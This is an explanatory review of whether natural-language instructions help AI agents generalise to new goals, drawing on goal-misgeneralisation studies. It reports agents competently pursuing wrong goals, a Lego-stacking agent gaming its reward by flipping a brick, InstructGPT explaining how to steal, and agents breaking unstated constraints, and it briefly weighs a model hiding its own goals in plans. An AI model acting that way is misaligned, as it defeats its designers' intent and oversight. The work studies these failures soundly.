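# Does natural language help instruction-following agents generalise to goals outside their training?

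## Instructions, goals and what counts as a new goal

An instruction-following agent is a computer system that receives a goal in words and chooses actions to achieve it. It may control a robot arm, a video game character or a web browser. Its developers can train it on only a limited set of sentences and situations, but they want it to pursue the right goal when either is new. Researchers disagree about how much language contributes to this form of generalisation. Some hold that a sentence specifies a goal more precisely than other training signals do. Others think language helps because a model trained on text already has knowledge of the world. Sceptics credit the variety of the training and suspect that a goal code without words would often work about as well.

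### How an agent learns to follow an instruction

At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, together with its instruction, and picks an action. Its policy is the learned rule for choosing that action. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, write the policy as π(a | o, l), the probability of action a given recent observations o and a language instruction l. In practice the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its numerical weights.

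*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simple world for studying such policies, a two-dimensional grid of rooms with coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors. The agent sees a patch of seven by seven cells in front of it and gets a text instruction such as "go to the red ball". A grammar with about thirty words generates some 2.48 × 10¹⁹ different instructions. This is template language, which a program assembles from a small vocabulary and fixed patterns. Most of the work reviewed in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) used synthetic language of this sort.

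One of the two standard ways to train the policy is reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that scores the outcome. Training makes actions more likely if they led to a larger total r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A BabyAI agent gets no reward until it has carried out the whole instruction, and then gets 1 − 0.9n/n_max, where n is the number of steps it took and n_max is the number allowed. A quick success therefore gives a reward of nearly 1, and success on the last allowed step gives 0.1.

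Imitation learning trains the agent on recordings of a competent demonstrator (in BabyAI, a hand-written program) instead of using a reward. Training raises the probability that the agent's policy assigns to the demonstrator's action, given the same situation and instruction.

Imitation needs less data than reinforcement learning. On the level GoToRedBall, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimated that an agent needs about 50,000 to 62,000 demonstrations to reach a 99% success rate, compared with 261,000 to 334,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. But a 99% success rate doesn't show that the agent uses the instruction. In the level GoToObj, the room holds a single object, so an agent can succeed without understanding any language. GoToRedBall has other objects in the room, but Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues don't list understanding "go to" instructions among the skills it requires,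 presumably because the target is always the red ball. GoToLocal is the first level where the agent needs the instruction, which picks out one of several objects. Reaching a 99% success rate there takes an estimated 149,000 to 193,000 demonstrations, or roughly a million episodes of reinforcement learning.

### Four ways in which a goal can be new

An out-of-distribution goal is a goal, or a combination of goal and situation, of a kind that the agent did not encounter in training. The term covers quite different cases, as some variations on the red ball show.

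| What is new | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The phrasing | "go to the red ball" | "head for the ball that is red" |
| The combination | red boxes, red keys, blue balls, green balls | "go to the red ball" |
| A word or concept | balls, boxes and keys only | "go to the red pyramid" |
| The failure of a shortcut | "go to the red ball", with the ball always in the top right corner | the same sentence, with the ball somewhere else |

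Gao and colleagues put rephrasing in its own category because it changes neither the scene nor the correct behaviour. Current robots still have trouble with it, even though it looks like the easiest case. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) reports a test of π0.5, a vision-language-action model (a robot policy built on a model pretrained on images and text, which takes images and an instruction and outputs movements). The task was to put an apple in a pan, and the experimenters varied only the instruction, keeping the apple in the same place. π0.5 was sensitive to paraphrase. Given the vaguer instruction "Put the apple away", the arm moved about at random without targeting the apple. This was one task, in a paper whose own competing system did better, so it is stronger evidence that the model is fragile than of how common the problem is.

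Researchers usually test agents on new combinations of known words by holding some pairings out of training. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, split the colours and the shapes into two groups each. They trained agents on three of the four pairings of groups and tested them on the fourth. Each room held two objects, and the wrong one could share its colour or its shape with the target. If the wrong object were always a different colour from the target, an agent could pass by using only the colour word.

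A new word is harder, since nothing in the training connects "pyramid" with anything the agent can see. An agent trained from scratch can only guess. A language encoder pretrained on a large body of text may place the unfamiliar word near familiar ones, and *ACTRCE* (2019) reports that agents with pretrained sentence embeddings handled instructions containing unseen words. An instruction with a new word can also be a rephrasing of an old goal, as when "Go to the crimson ball" refers to a red ball the agent has already learned to reach. Hardly any English word is new to an agent built on a large language model, though the link between the word and a movement may well be new.

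In the shortcut case, every word and object is familiar. A shortcut is a feature that coincided with success in training but is not what the goal refers to. If the red ball was always in the top right corner, then "go to the red ball" and "go to the top right corner" earned the same reward in every episode and produced the same demonstrations. Such training data are confounded, and adding more of the same data will not distinguish the two goals. If a test then moves the ball, the taxonomy of Gao and colleagues would classify this as a change in object positions. That describes the scene correctly, but the difficulty comes from the agent's training history. The position would not be new to an agent trained with the ball in many different parts of the room.

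### Losing competence and pursuing the wrong goal

An agent that fails at a new goal may have stopped functioning, or it may be doing something else well. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show both failures in one agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, largely by following an expert bot that knew the order. When the experimenters flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they swapped the expert for a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot skilfully past the obstacles. It kept collecting penalties even though it could observe them, and scored worse than if it had done nothing.

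The second outcome is goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The standard demonstration comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ended the episode. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, in all of which the coin lay at the far right end, next to a wall. For the test, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agents still got through the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end.

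Several goals would fit that behaviour, including "go to the wall", so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. "Move right" is therefore the better description. The agents did not ignore the coin entirely, though, since they missed it somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it would have. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents pursued the coin far more reliably, and a larger share of such levels helped further.

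These agents received no instruction. Only the reward defined the intended goal, and on the training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward. The original experiment does not show whether an instruction containing the word "coin" would have led the agents to pursue the coin rather than the end of the level.

Position is only one kind of shortcut. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a much larger scale. They trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, some on one target and some on two in succession, then gave each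 agent 276 different pairs of objects to choose between. The training didn't determine which object the agents should choose, but their choices were still predictable. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and in about 90% of held-out pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape tended to outweigh colour in their mazes. Together with the gem result, this suggests that the feature an agent follows depends on the particular images, objects and network, and that a person's sense of what the goal is "really" about is a poor guide to which feature that will be.

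For an agent that takes instructions, a comparison of two scores can make the definition exact. Let c₁ be the goal in the instruction and c₂ another goal that could also come up at test. Let M₁ and M₂ measure how well the agent achieves each of them, for instance as success rates. The agent misgeneralises if

E(M₂ | c₁) > E(M₁ | c₁),

where E( · | c₁) is the average over test episodes in which the agent received the instruction for c₁. In words: given the instruction for c₁, the agent scores higher on the measure for c₂ than on the measure for c₁. Suppose that in 100 episodes with the instruction "go to the red ball" an agent reaches the ball 15 times and the empty top right corner 90 times. It meets the criterion, with the corner as c₂. An agent that reaches the ball 15 times and every other place about as rarely has lost its competence.

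The inequality can be misleading. If c₂ is something any agent does by accident, such as leaving the starting cell, M₂ will be high but uninformative, so M₂ should also be well above the scores for most other goals. Goals can also overlap on the map, so in the gem experiment Langosco and colleagues excluded cases where the only way to the gem led through the red line.

Langosco and colleagues' own definition depends on whether some goal explains the agent's path τ better than a fixed rule of reaction does, so nobody has to name c₂ beforehand. They compute p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R) for the goal-seeking explanation. This sums the probability of the path under each candidate reward function R, weighted by the prior probability η(R). They do the same for simple rules, which they call devices. If the reward is low and p_agt(τ) is the larger number, the policy has misgeneralised its goal. The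 method worked as intended on constructed paths in a small grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that walked to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for one that wandered after its starting point had moved. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to perform the task well. Without this condition, an agent that cannot recognise a red ball in dim light would count as having the wrong goal. A more recent formal treatment, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), also requires that capability survive the change of setting. It proves that if training does not distinguish between two sufficiently different goals, it may produce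 an agent that optimises the wrong one elsewhere. Which goal the agent ends up with depends on the training method.

Experimenters who cannot compute any of this can use an easier check. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a mouse must find cheese in a maze but may learn to go to a corner instead. The experimenters scored the trained mouse again with a reward, not used in training, for reaching the corner. The scores suggested that policies that missed the cheese could still reach the corner, so poor navigation was not the main cause of failure.

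### Where language enters, and what would show that it helped

In π(a | o, l), the instruction l is an input to the policy, which is the use of language most people have in mind. Language can also determine the reward. A separate model checks whether the agent's situation matches an instruction such as "go to the red ball" and sets the reward accordingly. Luketina and colleagues describe systems that learn such a model from examples of instructions paired with goal states. A third use is to train the agent to produce sentences such as "this was correct because the ball is red", in the hope that the network will keep track of colour, even if nobody needs the sentences later. Finally, language can relabel past episodes. If an agent told to go to the red ball ends up at a blue box, the trainer can relabel the episode "go to the blue box" and use it as a successful example.

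Whatever role language plays, an agent that has it usually differs in other ways from one that doesn't. It may have more information about the goal, more varied tasks, or a much larger network pretrained on web text. A comparison isolates the effect of language only if both agents have the same episodes, network and amount of training, and the agent without language gets the same information about the goal in another form.

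A common control replaces each instruction with an arbitrary identifier, called a "one-hot" code, such as 1 for the red door and 2 for the blue door. *ACTRCE* found that agents given sentences could generalise to unseen goals and agents given one-hot codes could not. This comparison is not decisive, because the network learns each one-hot code separately, so the code for an unseen goal has had no training and could hardly have worked. In *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), one-hot codes did as well as sentences or better when there were few instructions, but fell behind as the number grew. Sentences supply parts that recur across instructions. A pair of numbers, one for colour and one for shape, would supply those too, so it is a better control for testing new combinations.

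One way to test whether the meaning of the words matters is to scramble them. *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (2022) reports a test that randomly turned every word piece in the input into another, which keeps the pattern of a sentence but destroys its meaning. A pretrained language model still helped the agent with new combinations, though it may need more training data to adapt. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) compares real words with identifiers in two methods that use short descriptions to explore an environment. One method did about a third better with real words, and the other showed no significant difference.

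Hill and colleagues compared an agent that received language with one that did not. Both agents were placed in a grid with four objects of one type and four of another, where only one type gave a reward. One agent was told the name of the rewarded type, while the other had to work it out by picking an object and seeing whether it gave a reward. To keep the comparison fair, they counted only episodes in which the first pick was right. Performance dropped by a similar amount for both agents between familiar and unseen combinations of colour and shape. Hill and colleagues call this "not conclusive", but the result makes it hard to assume that language explains the good generalisation in their other experiments.

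None of these comparisons involves a shortcut. To test one, both agents would have to train with the red ball always in the corner and then face a ball in the middle of the room, one with the sentence and one with the pair of numbers. The words would have helped the agent choose the ball over the corner only if the agent with the sentence went to the ball more often. A simpler check to run first is to keep the same scene but change the instruction to "go to the blue box". If the agent still walks to the corner, it isn't using the instruction.

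## The view that language pins down the goal

The CoinRun agents ran to the right-hand end of the level because the coin was always there in training. An obvious response is to give them an instruction such as "get the coin", which identifies the coin, rather than the end of the level, as the goal. On this view, goal misgeneralisation is largely a failure of communication between designer and agent, and natural language is the best way to fix it.

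### Causal confusion

Starace (2023) develops this view in the most detail, in *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam. Starace traces goal misgeneralisation to causal confusion, a learner's mistake about what causes what in its data. In CoinRun, touching the coin causes the reward, but in the training levels the agent also reaches the right-hand end whenever it gets the reward. Starace expects the agent to learn the wrong goal when that goal is easier to learn, and "keep moving right" is presumably easier for a network to learn than picking out a small coin in a cluttered picture.

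Designers can address the problem in three ways. They can intervene, for example by moving the coin and checking whether the reward moves with it. They can vary the training levels and hope that the coin sometimes appears away from the wall. Or they can specify the task more fully, which is the option Starace pursues. Interventions are getting harder as the field shifts towards learning from fixed recordings, in which nobody can move the coin. Variation helps only if it separates the right features, and designers often don't know which shortcuts their data contain.

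Research on image classifiers starts from a similar diagnosis. *Interactive Model Correction with Natural Language* gives the example of a bird classifier that relies on the background of the photograph, and argues that avoiding such correlations "necessarily requires additional information beyond labeled data". A network might learn the right feature by luck, but not reliably. Labels for every shortcut or a balanced data set would supply the information, but either would require annotation on nearly the scale of the original data, which is much more work than writing a sentence.

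### The argument in entropies

Starace treats specifying a task as an act of communication. A requester has a notion N in mind, such as fetching the coin, and cannot transmit it directly. The requester therefore chooses an expression of it, N_L, in some language L. "Language" is meant broadly here, so that rewards, demonstrations and one-hot codes count as languages alongside English. The information content of a notion or an expression is its entropy,

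H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

the average uncertainty about X, in bits, before anyone learns its value. Two equally likely goals have an entropy of one bit and four have two bits.

An expression usually compresses the notion it stands for. Compression is intrinsic if the language lacks the means to say more. For example, nobody can ask for the absence of something in a language with no word for negation. Compression is extrinsic if the speaker could have said more but chose not to, as when people say "go to the block" without saying which leg to lift. In both cases, one expression may fit several notions, and the agent may learn the wrong one.

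Rewards should suffer more from both, on this account. A reward is a single number, whereas a sentence has parts that carry separate pieces of information. Rewards are also awkward to write, so designers fall back on crude ones. For the same engineering effort, Starace expects that

H(N_R) < H(N_NL) ≤ H(N),

where N_R is the expression in rewards and N_NL the expression in natural language. This is an expectation and not a theorem, and the thesis goes on to test the approach on BabyAI agents.

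The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) describe an experiment in which a reward failed to specify the intended goal. Popov and colleagues wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face. The agent flipped the red brick over, which also raised its bottom face. Both stacking and flipping earned the reward, whereas the instruction "put the red brick on top of the blue brick" fits only stacking. A better reward could also have distinguished the two, since a program can check whether one brick rests on another. The example is therefore evidence that people write rewards badly, not that a numerical reward is unable to distinguish the two.

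The right-hand half of the inequality can fail because people can phrase the same goal in many ways. Starace accepts that the mapping between notions and expressions is many-to-many. Suppose "fetch the coin" and "reach the right-hand wall" are the only possible goals and are equally likely, so that H(N) is one bit. If each goal has four phrasings and the requester picks one at random, eight sentences are equally likely. H(N_NL), the entropy of the wording, is then three bits, which contradicts the right-hand half. That half is guaranteed only if each notion has one fixed expression.

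The left-hand half can be true without supporting the argument. A requester who picked one of eight nonsense words at random, regardless of the goal, would also produce three bits of entropy but communicate nothing.

### The uncertainty that remains

The argument needs a different quantity, the uncertainty about the goal that remains for someone who has heard the words. Writing W for the wording, this is

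H(N | W) = Σ p(w) H(N | W = w),

and the information that the wording gives about the goal is I(N; W) = H(N) − H(N | W). However many paraphrases there are, I(N; W) cannot exceed H(N). The entropy of the wording splits into two parts, H(W) = I(N; W) + H(W | N), and the second part is only the speaker's freedom of phrasing. With four phrasings per goal, the three bits consist of one bit about the goal and two bits of style. With the nonsense words, all three bits are style.

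Starace's claim then becomes H(N | W) < H(N | R), where R is the record of rewards the agent received. Both goals fit the record from the CoinRun training levels, so H(N | R) is one bit. Whether H(N | W) is lower depends on who interprets the words.

| Who hears "get the coin" | Probability given to the coin | Uncertainty left | Bits removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reader of English | 1 | 0 | 1 |
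| A reader who is fairly sure what "coin" means | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| A policy that learned the words only on levels where coin and wall coincide | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule. Let A be the hypothesis that "coin" refers to the coin, B the hypothesis that it refers to the right-hand wall, and D the training data. Then

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

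In every training level the agent was told to "get the coin", the coin lay beside the wall, and going there earned the reward. Both hypotheses predict this equally well, so the first ratio on the right is 1, and adding more such levels would not change the odds. To this policy, the instruction is only an input that occurred alongside reward.

Even odds are probably too optimistic, because networks are biased towards some goals over others. Suppose this one gives 95% to the wall. Its remaining uncertainty is then only 0.29 bits, lower than the fairly sure reader's 0.47, but most of its probability is on the wrong goal. A better measure is −log₂ of the probability that the learner gives to the intended goal, which is 4.3 bits for this policy and 0.15 for the fairly sure reader.

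The policy could learn what "coin" means if the word also appeared in other instructions, such as "put the coin in the box", in rooms where the coin is far from any right-hand wall. It could then apply what it learned to "get the coin". Starace lists this as an advantage of expressions built from parts. But the information comes from situations in which the coin and the wall are apart, and a policy instructed in a code built from parts would benefit from them too.

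The reward in CoinRun was also a precise and correct specification. A programmer who reads the code knows exactly what the goal is, but the agent never reads the code and only receives the rewards. Shah and colleagues make this point in the subtitle of their paper, "Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals". A policy likewise can't get the goal from a sentence unless it can already read that sentence.

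### Covering the space of language

An earlier version of the argument concerns the reward instead of the policy. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed training a reward model, a network that learns from a user's feedback how good an outcome is and then supplies the reward for an agent. The reward model has to be right about situations the agent has never visited, or it cannot steer the agent towards the good ones and away from the bad ones. Machine learning models tend to be unreliable on inputs unlike their training data, and Leike and colleagues think this is worse for a reward model than for a policy, because further training can sometimes repair a policy, but only if the reward model still works.

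They suggest making the reward depend on natural-language instructions, and perhaps having the model represent situations internally in language as well. If the training data cover the space of natural-language paragraphs densely enough, unfamiliar inputs might become very rare. They add that such a model might generalise in ways that people find easier to predict.

"Densely" cannot mean sentence by sentence, because even BabyAI's small grammar yields far more instructions than any data set could hold. A model would have to generalise from a tiny sample. The reward model also takes in a situation along with each instruction. "Get the coin" may be the most familiar sentence in the data set even if no coin in the middle of a level appears there. Describing the situation in words would help with this only if the words recorded where the coin was. "The character has reached the end of the level"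 describes the training and test levels equally well but omits the coin's position. Leike and colleagues offered the idea as a direction to explore and reported no test of it.

### Goals stored as text

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss agents that can read from the start. Their "language agent" is a large language model inside a program that stores the agent's goals, beliefs, plans and observations as ordinary sentences. The program passes the relevant sentences to the model, which writes a plan that determines what the agent does. The goal is therefore a line of text that anyone can inspect, and training didn't have to encode it in the network's weights.

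They argue that such agents avoid two common routes to a wrong goal. The first is mistaking a means for an end. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to open chests with keys, in levels with many chests and few keys. In levels with many keys and few chests, the agents kept collecting keys they didn't need. Similarly, Shah and colleagues' agent, which gathered apples and picked up shields against monsters, kept picking up shields when there were no monsters. In both cases, rewarding the agent for reaching the goal had also reinforced the means. A language agent told in writing that its goal is to open chests, and that keys open them, would stop collecting keys once it had enough, because the language model can work out that extra keys are useless.

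The other route involves two features that always appeared together in training, like the colour and shape of the yellow line that Langosco and colleagues used as a target. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the designer can state which feature matters, and that a language agent will understand this even though it has never seen the two apart.

The argument about keys is persuasive. The argument about colour and shape assumes that the designer knows there is a choice to make. Suppose the designer had written "go to the yellow diagonal line", and at test the agent meets a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Neither fits the description, and even a perfect reader of English would not know which to prefer. One bit of uncertainty remains because nobody thought to settle the question. Designers can settle a distinction in words once they have thought of it, but shortcuts mostly cause problems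 when the designer has missed the distinction.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also claim that a goal in natural language has a clear interpretation even in unfamiliar situations. They base this on the knowledge evident in models such as GPT-4, and did not test agents on the chests or the maze. But the model that interprets the goal is also trained, and DeepMind (2022) notes that goal misgeneralisation can occur in any learning system, including language models that pick up a task from a few examples. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite a case from Shah and colleagues in which InstructGPT, trained to answer harmless questions helpfully, also explained how to steal without getting caught. A reader's comment on their essay raises a related worry that, as the world changes, the language model may lack concepts it needs to understand the new situation. The goal file would be unchanged, but the model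 might no longer interpret it as its author meant it.

They do consider the possibility that a future model has goals of its own and slips them into its plans. They reply that nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent, and that it could carry out a long scheme only by writing it into a memory that people can read. The first part of this reply is out of date. Today's agents typically give the model a list of tools and let it propose actions directly, so it has clear evidence that its outputs drive an agent.

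### What an instruction leaves out

Anwar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that natural language still underspecifies goals, though it may be a richer and more natural way to specify them than hand-written objective functions. People are especially likely to omit what should stay unchanged, a long-standing difficulty in AI known as the frame problem. Someone who asks a robot for the coin on the shelf doesn't add that it should leave the vase next to it standing. A robot that follows the instruction faithfully may therefore fetch the coin and knock over the vase.

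*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines an underspecified request as one whose wording and available context together don't determine a unique intended sequence of actions. This differs from ambiguity, which is a property of the expression. "Delete the old files" contains no ambiguous word, but it doesn't specify how old the files must be. In the notation above, the relevant uncertainty is H(N | W, C), which is conditioned on the context C as well as the wording W.

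Defenders of language can reply that competent listeners fill such gaps all the time, and that a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing is a competent listener. *Natural language alignment*, an essay on AI safety, offers an extreme version of this view. It suggests giving an advanced AI the research literature on alignment and a simple command to be aligned in the sense the researchers were trying to describe. In 2018, Leike and colleagues argued more cautiously that if an agent has already learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation, communicating a goal in terms of them could take far less effort than teaching those concepts from scratch.

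The reply has some force, but it changes the argument. If a short sentence is enough because the listener has already ruled out most of what the speaker might have meant, much of the success comes from the listener's knowledge. That knowledge also has limits. *Position* (2026), which defends formal languages against wholesale replacement by natural language, argues that inferring an unstated constraint depends on the kind of constraint and on how much context the two parties share. The listener has to understand the particular speaker's knowledge and preferences. Text from the web is a good guide to what people generally want from a tidy kitchen, but it is a poor guide to where a given family keeps its mugs.

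People rely on the listener more as tasks get longer. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed fifty participants demonstrations of fifteen manipulation tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give another person. The average instruction grew from 9.1 words for one-step tasks to only 15.8 for tasks with three or more steps. Instructions mentioned 95% of the required actions, objects and destinations in the one-step tasks but 74% in the longer ones, and the share they named directly fell from 89% to 27%. This is extrinsic compression. Starace expected less of it in natural language because people find language comfortable, but that comfort seems to be part of why they leave so much out.

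Xu and Wu then tested which gaps in an instruction a robot policy can fill, using π0.5, the vision-language-action model that had trouble with "Put the apple away". On 120 simulated tasks, it succeeded 38.0% of the time when the instruction named every action, object and destination. Replacing names with descriptions that the robot had to resolve by looking at the scene lowered the success rate by 2.8 percentage points. Leaving the references out lowered it by 11.1 points, and stating only what the person wanted to achieve, as in "I want the objects sorted by color", lowered it by 15.2. The policy did fairly well when it could find the missing information in the scene, but much less well when it had to work out the goal. Success rates don't show whether a robot that failed was pursuing a different goal or carrying out the right one badly, and some of the vaguer instructions might have been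 unclear to a person too.

Agents built on recent large language models should be better at understanding instructions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty configurations of such agents, pairing five models with four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). It used six defective versions of each of 48 computer tasks, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing, and scored every run against the original, complete task. Defective goals lowered the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points. Defective constraints lowered it by only 2.1 points, but they lowered the share of runs that respected the constraints by 73.0 points. In one task, the full instructions put certain private material off limits, and a defective version omitted the prohibition.

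Part of the 73-point drop comes from the scoring, since an agent can break a rule that it had no way to guess. *LHAW* (2026), which removes information from long tasks in a similar way, rates each missing piece by how critical it is and how easily an agent could guess it. Breaking down the 73-point drop in this way would make it easier to interpret. The drop is still evidence against the idea that a model trained on a lot of text will supply whatever the user forgot. An agent that finishes the job but ignores an unstated limit looks much like one that has misgeneralised its goal, although the cause here is missing information rather than a shortcut learned in training.

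Anwar and colleagues suggest clarifying questions as one remedy, and language makes these easy to ask. In AM-Bench nobody answered the agents' questions, which accounts for some of the unfinished runs. Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete task. By this estimate, answers would have let the agents finish much of the work they left undone but would have prevented few of the broken constraints, presumably because an agent that can finish without the missing rule has little reason to ask about it.

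## The view that language brings in knowledge the training data lack

On the second view, language mainly contributes the listener's background knowledge. The CoinRun training levels could not shift a learner's initial odds between the coin and the wall, but anyone who has played a few video games would start with odds strongly in favour of the coin. A network with random initial weights lacks this background. A language model trained on web text has plenty of it, and its answers to questions about a described task can supply the missing odds. These odds are a language-model prior, a preference among hypotheses or features that comes from text rather than from the task's own data.

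### From a description to a score

Choi, Cundy and colleagues (2022), in *LMPriors*, give a general method for building such a prior. An ordinary learning algorithm fits a model to the numbers in each column of a dataset but ignores the column headings. Choi and colleagues give a language model the names and descriptions of the variables, plus a sentence or two of context, and use its answers to modify the algorithm. Analysts do much the same by hand when they delete a column that is obviously irrelevant.

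For feature selection, which means deciding which columns the learner may use, the prompt begins by describing the task. In one experiment, a medical institute wants to predict breast cancer from the characteristics of cell nuclei. Four worked examples follow, each with a variable's name, its description, the answer Y (important) or N (not important), and a short explanation. "Lump size" gets Y and "patient name" gets N. The prompt then gives the name and description of the variable in question and stops after "Answer:". Choi and colleagues used GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, and took the probabilities it gave to Y and N as the next word. The score is

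score(c) = log p(Y | c) − log p(N | c),

where c is the prompt. The learner keeps the variable if the score exceeds a threshold τ, and then trains as usual on the variables that remain.

Suppose the table contains "cell radius" and "wine acidity", a stray column from another dataset. If the model gives cell radius a probability of 0.80 for Y and 0.10 for N, the score is ln 8, or about 2.1. If it gives wine acidity 0.05 and 0.90, the score is about −2.9. (These probabilities are invented.) With τ = 0, the learner trains on the first column but not the second. In a small dataset, acidity might happen to track cancer quite well, and a method that used only the table's values might keep it. The score does not depend on those values, so a coincidence in them cannot raise it, which makes the idea attractive as a remedy for shortcuts.

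### What the experiments measured

Choi and colleagues mixed columns from one public dataset into another and tested whether GPT-3 could pick out the added ones. It separated the two sets completely in three of the four mixtures they plot. In the fourth, it kept age and gender, from a census dataset, as relevant to breast cancer, which is reasonable. In a related test, adding 30 breast cancer columns to a census dataset lowered a classifier's accuracy at predicting income from 89.5% to 85.1%, and filtering restored it to 89.5%. Filtering recovered the whole loss in two of four such mixtures and part of it in the other two. However, the test sets were small. The one for income was a fifth of 569 rows, or 114, so the loss and recovery amount to five rows. Columns about tumours are also easy to recognise by name as irrelevant to income.

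A harder test used 281 census variables to predict whether a Californian's commute took more than 20 minutes. GPT-3 selected 59 of them. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, reached 83% accuracy with these 59, compared with 74% with all the variables and 73% with a selection by mRMR, a standard statistical method. With three other classifiers, GPT-3's selection was only one point better than the full set. Lasso, which drops variables using the data alone, matched GPT-3's selection on both classifiers with which Choi and colleagues tried it.

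In the causal experiment, the prior enters as odds. The task is to decide which of two variables causes the other, for example whether altitude affects rainfall or the reverse. The modified learner computes

log [p(x → y | c) / p(y → x | c)] + f(D),

where the first term comes from GPT-3's reading of the names and descriptions and the second from a method that analyses the measurements. On the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a public collection of about a hundred such problems, the measurements alone gave the right direction 58.7% of the time. GPT-3 alone was right 83.5% of the time, and the combination 84.5%. The best purely data-driven method that Choi and colleagues knew of scored 83.3%. Nearly all of the accuracy therefore came from the descriptions, and the measurements added about one pair.

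The third experiment is the only one with an agent. It has to reach a goal square on a small island, and the reward contains no penalty for stepping into the water. Choi and colleagues added a term to the reward r for taking action a in state s:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + p(good | c) − p(bad | c).

The prompt contained the fact that the robot was not waterproof, a few judgements about other squares (a pit is bad, money is good), and a question about entering a square at a given distance from water. The resulting extra rewards were −1 in the water, −0.3 next to it, and 0.6 and 0.95 further away. Over 100,000 training steps, agents with the extra reward entered the water 2,917 times on average, compared with 8,278 for agents without it.

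Both kinds of agent ended up with the best policy, so the prior made learning safer but did not correct a wrong goal. A designer who knows to write that the robot isn't waterproof, and to describe each square by its distance from water, could also have penalised water directly. Choi and colleagues did not compare the two approaches.

None of these experiments tests an instruction or an unseen goal. Each table had one fixed target to predict, and the agent trained on one island with one destination. The experiments show that knowledge from text can help a learner that lacks it, which makes it plausible that such knowledge would also make an agent more likely to pursue the coin than the wall.

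### Memorised answers and misleading names

GPT-3's success on the causal pairs might come from general knowledge or from having seen the benchmark. The prompt also came close to some of the answers, since one of its worked examples says that altitude affects radiation and one of the test pairs is altitude and rainfall. The survey *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023) describes a test in which Kıcıman and colleagues gave later models the first columns of the Tübingen dataset and asked them to fill in the rest. GPT-3.5 recalled 58% of the remaining cells and 19% of entire rows without error, and GPT-4 recalled 61% and 25%.

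Memorisation may not explain the accuracy, and the survey concludes that it has only a marginal influence on causal reasoning. *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) supports this conclusion, with very similar results for cause-effect pairs that the models could have memorised and for random pairs. *Causal Parrots* (2023) objects that a high score on the Tübingen pairs, especially from a model that never looks at the measurements, doesn't show that the model can infer causes. It adds that the creators of the collection don't guarantee that all its answers are correct. The objection is weaker against using the model's answers as a prior than against claiming that the model can reason, since a prior is supposed to come from outside the data. But a prior has to be right about cases nobody has written up, and a model that has memorised the answers to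 the Tübingen pairs can score well without being right about those cases.

The problem has persisted with newer benchmarks. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) ran reconstruction tests on widely used causal graphs and concluded that the results cast doubt on current benchmarks. More reassuringly, *LLM-FE* (2025) used GPT-3.5 to propose new features and found modest but consistent gains, including on datasets known not to be in the model's training data. However, it kept only the proposals that improved predictions, so it could use the data to correct the model's mistakes.

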